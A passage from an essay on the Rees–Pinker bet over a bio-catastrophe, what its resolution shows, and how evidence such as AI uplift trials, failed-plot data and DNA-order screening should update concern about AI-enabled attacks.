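Rees first offered his bet in 2002, long before anyone took it. Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, quotes Rees's reasons. Rees expected that by 2020 "thousands – even millions – of people" would be able to cause a biological disaster. He worried about organised terrorists and about "individual weirdos" who thought like people who write computer viruses. He added "bioerror" to cover accidents with the same effect.

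In 2022, a year after leaving the bet unsettled, Rees and Pinker agreed on a test. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 public health agencies had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024) explains that they took the test from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus because a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline. The question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (Metaculus, 2020), resolved as no, so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

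The result is weak evidence of where the virus came from. Ridley, who thinks a laboratory leak is likely, reviewed the listed agencies in December 2024 and found that most had expressed no view and that Public Health England no longer existed. He thought the Chinese agency and the World Health Organization would never blame a Chinese laboratory. Shortly before he won, Pinker told Ridley that he was uncertain but would put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. Pinker therefore believed that Rees was probably right about the science, and he wrote that winning would not resolve the question.

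A few weeks after the deadline, the CIA released an assessment that COVID most likely came from a laboratory, though it had low confidence in this finding (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). An earlier release would not have helped Rees, because the CIA is not a public health agency.

The bet is slightly more informative about deliberate attacks, since no known terrorist caused a million casualties before the deadline. Suppose a pessimist had given such an attack a 50 per cent chance and an optimist had given it 2 per cent. Its absence would favour the optimist by 98 to 50, or about two to one, which is modest evidence for Pinker. But the absence of an attack doesn't show whether thousands of people could have carried one out. Rees may have correctly estimated how many people would have the skill but overestimated how many would use it.

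### A fear that no evidence could reduce

A year without a catastrophic attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low, but if an attack would have increased concern, its absence should reduce concern slightly. Someone who treats every peaceful year as a lucky escape and every small attack as a sign of worse to come will grow more worried whatever happens, which the rules of probability do not allow.

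Suppose a person thinks the annual hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. After a catastrophe, they should be 98 per cent confident in the higher rate. After a year without one, their confidence in the higher rate should fall only from 50 to 48.7 per cent, because a quiet year was likely at either rate. Over decades without a catastrophe, these small reductions add up.

A rising hazard rate is especially easy to misuse, because someone can always say that the steep rise starts next year. Stating the starting rate and its growth in advance prevents this. Someone who believes that the rate began at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year should expect ten years without a catastrophe only 28 per cent of the time. If ten such years pass, the evidence favours a constant 0.1 per cent rate by about 3.6 to 1, and that person should admit it.

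Each of the other premises implies predictions that people can check without waiting decades for a catastrophe that may never come. Better uplift trials would test premise 2 most directly. If hundreds of beginners used the newest models in a laboratory for several months and did no better than beginners with a search engine, concern about untrained attackers should fall a lot. The trial would have to be larger than Active Site's to detect a modest benefit reliably.

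A second source of evidence would be the data series that Robin Hanson asked for on Overcoming Bias. Researchers could now build one from court records, failed plots and cyberattacks, with data from before AI assistants came into use. Deaths alone would be too rare to show a trend quickly, but failed plots might show one within a few years. If open-weight models keep improving and lone plotters still get no further than they used to, the argument will have failed a fair test, though early results for hacking support it.

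Defences can also be measured. Governments can secretly order dangerous DNA sequences and count how many suppliers refuse. Software companies know how long their customers take to install a security update and can compare that with the time an AI model needs to turn the update into an attack. Health agencies can rehearse an outbreak and time the response. Good results would justify less concern even if the number of would-be attackers stayed the same. Years without a catastrophe are much less reassuring when nobody outside a laboratory could use the dangerous model, or when an attack failed only because the attacker was incompetent.

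Dated forecasts help too. Rees predicted that by about 2028 ordinary individuals would hold power comparable to that of nuclear-armed states. The prediction is about what people can do, so the absence of an attack won't settle it, but trials and failed plots could. If they still show no sign of such power by then, anyone who relied on the forecast should become less worried rather than simply move the date to 2040.
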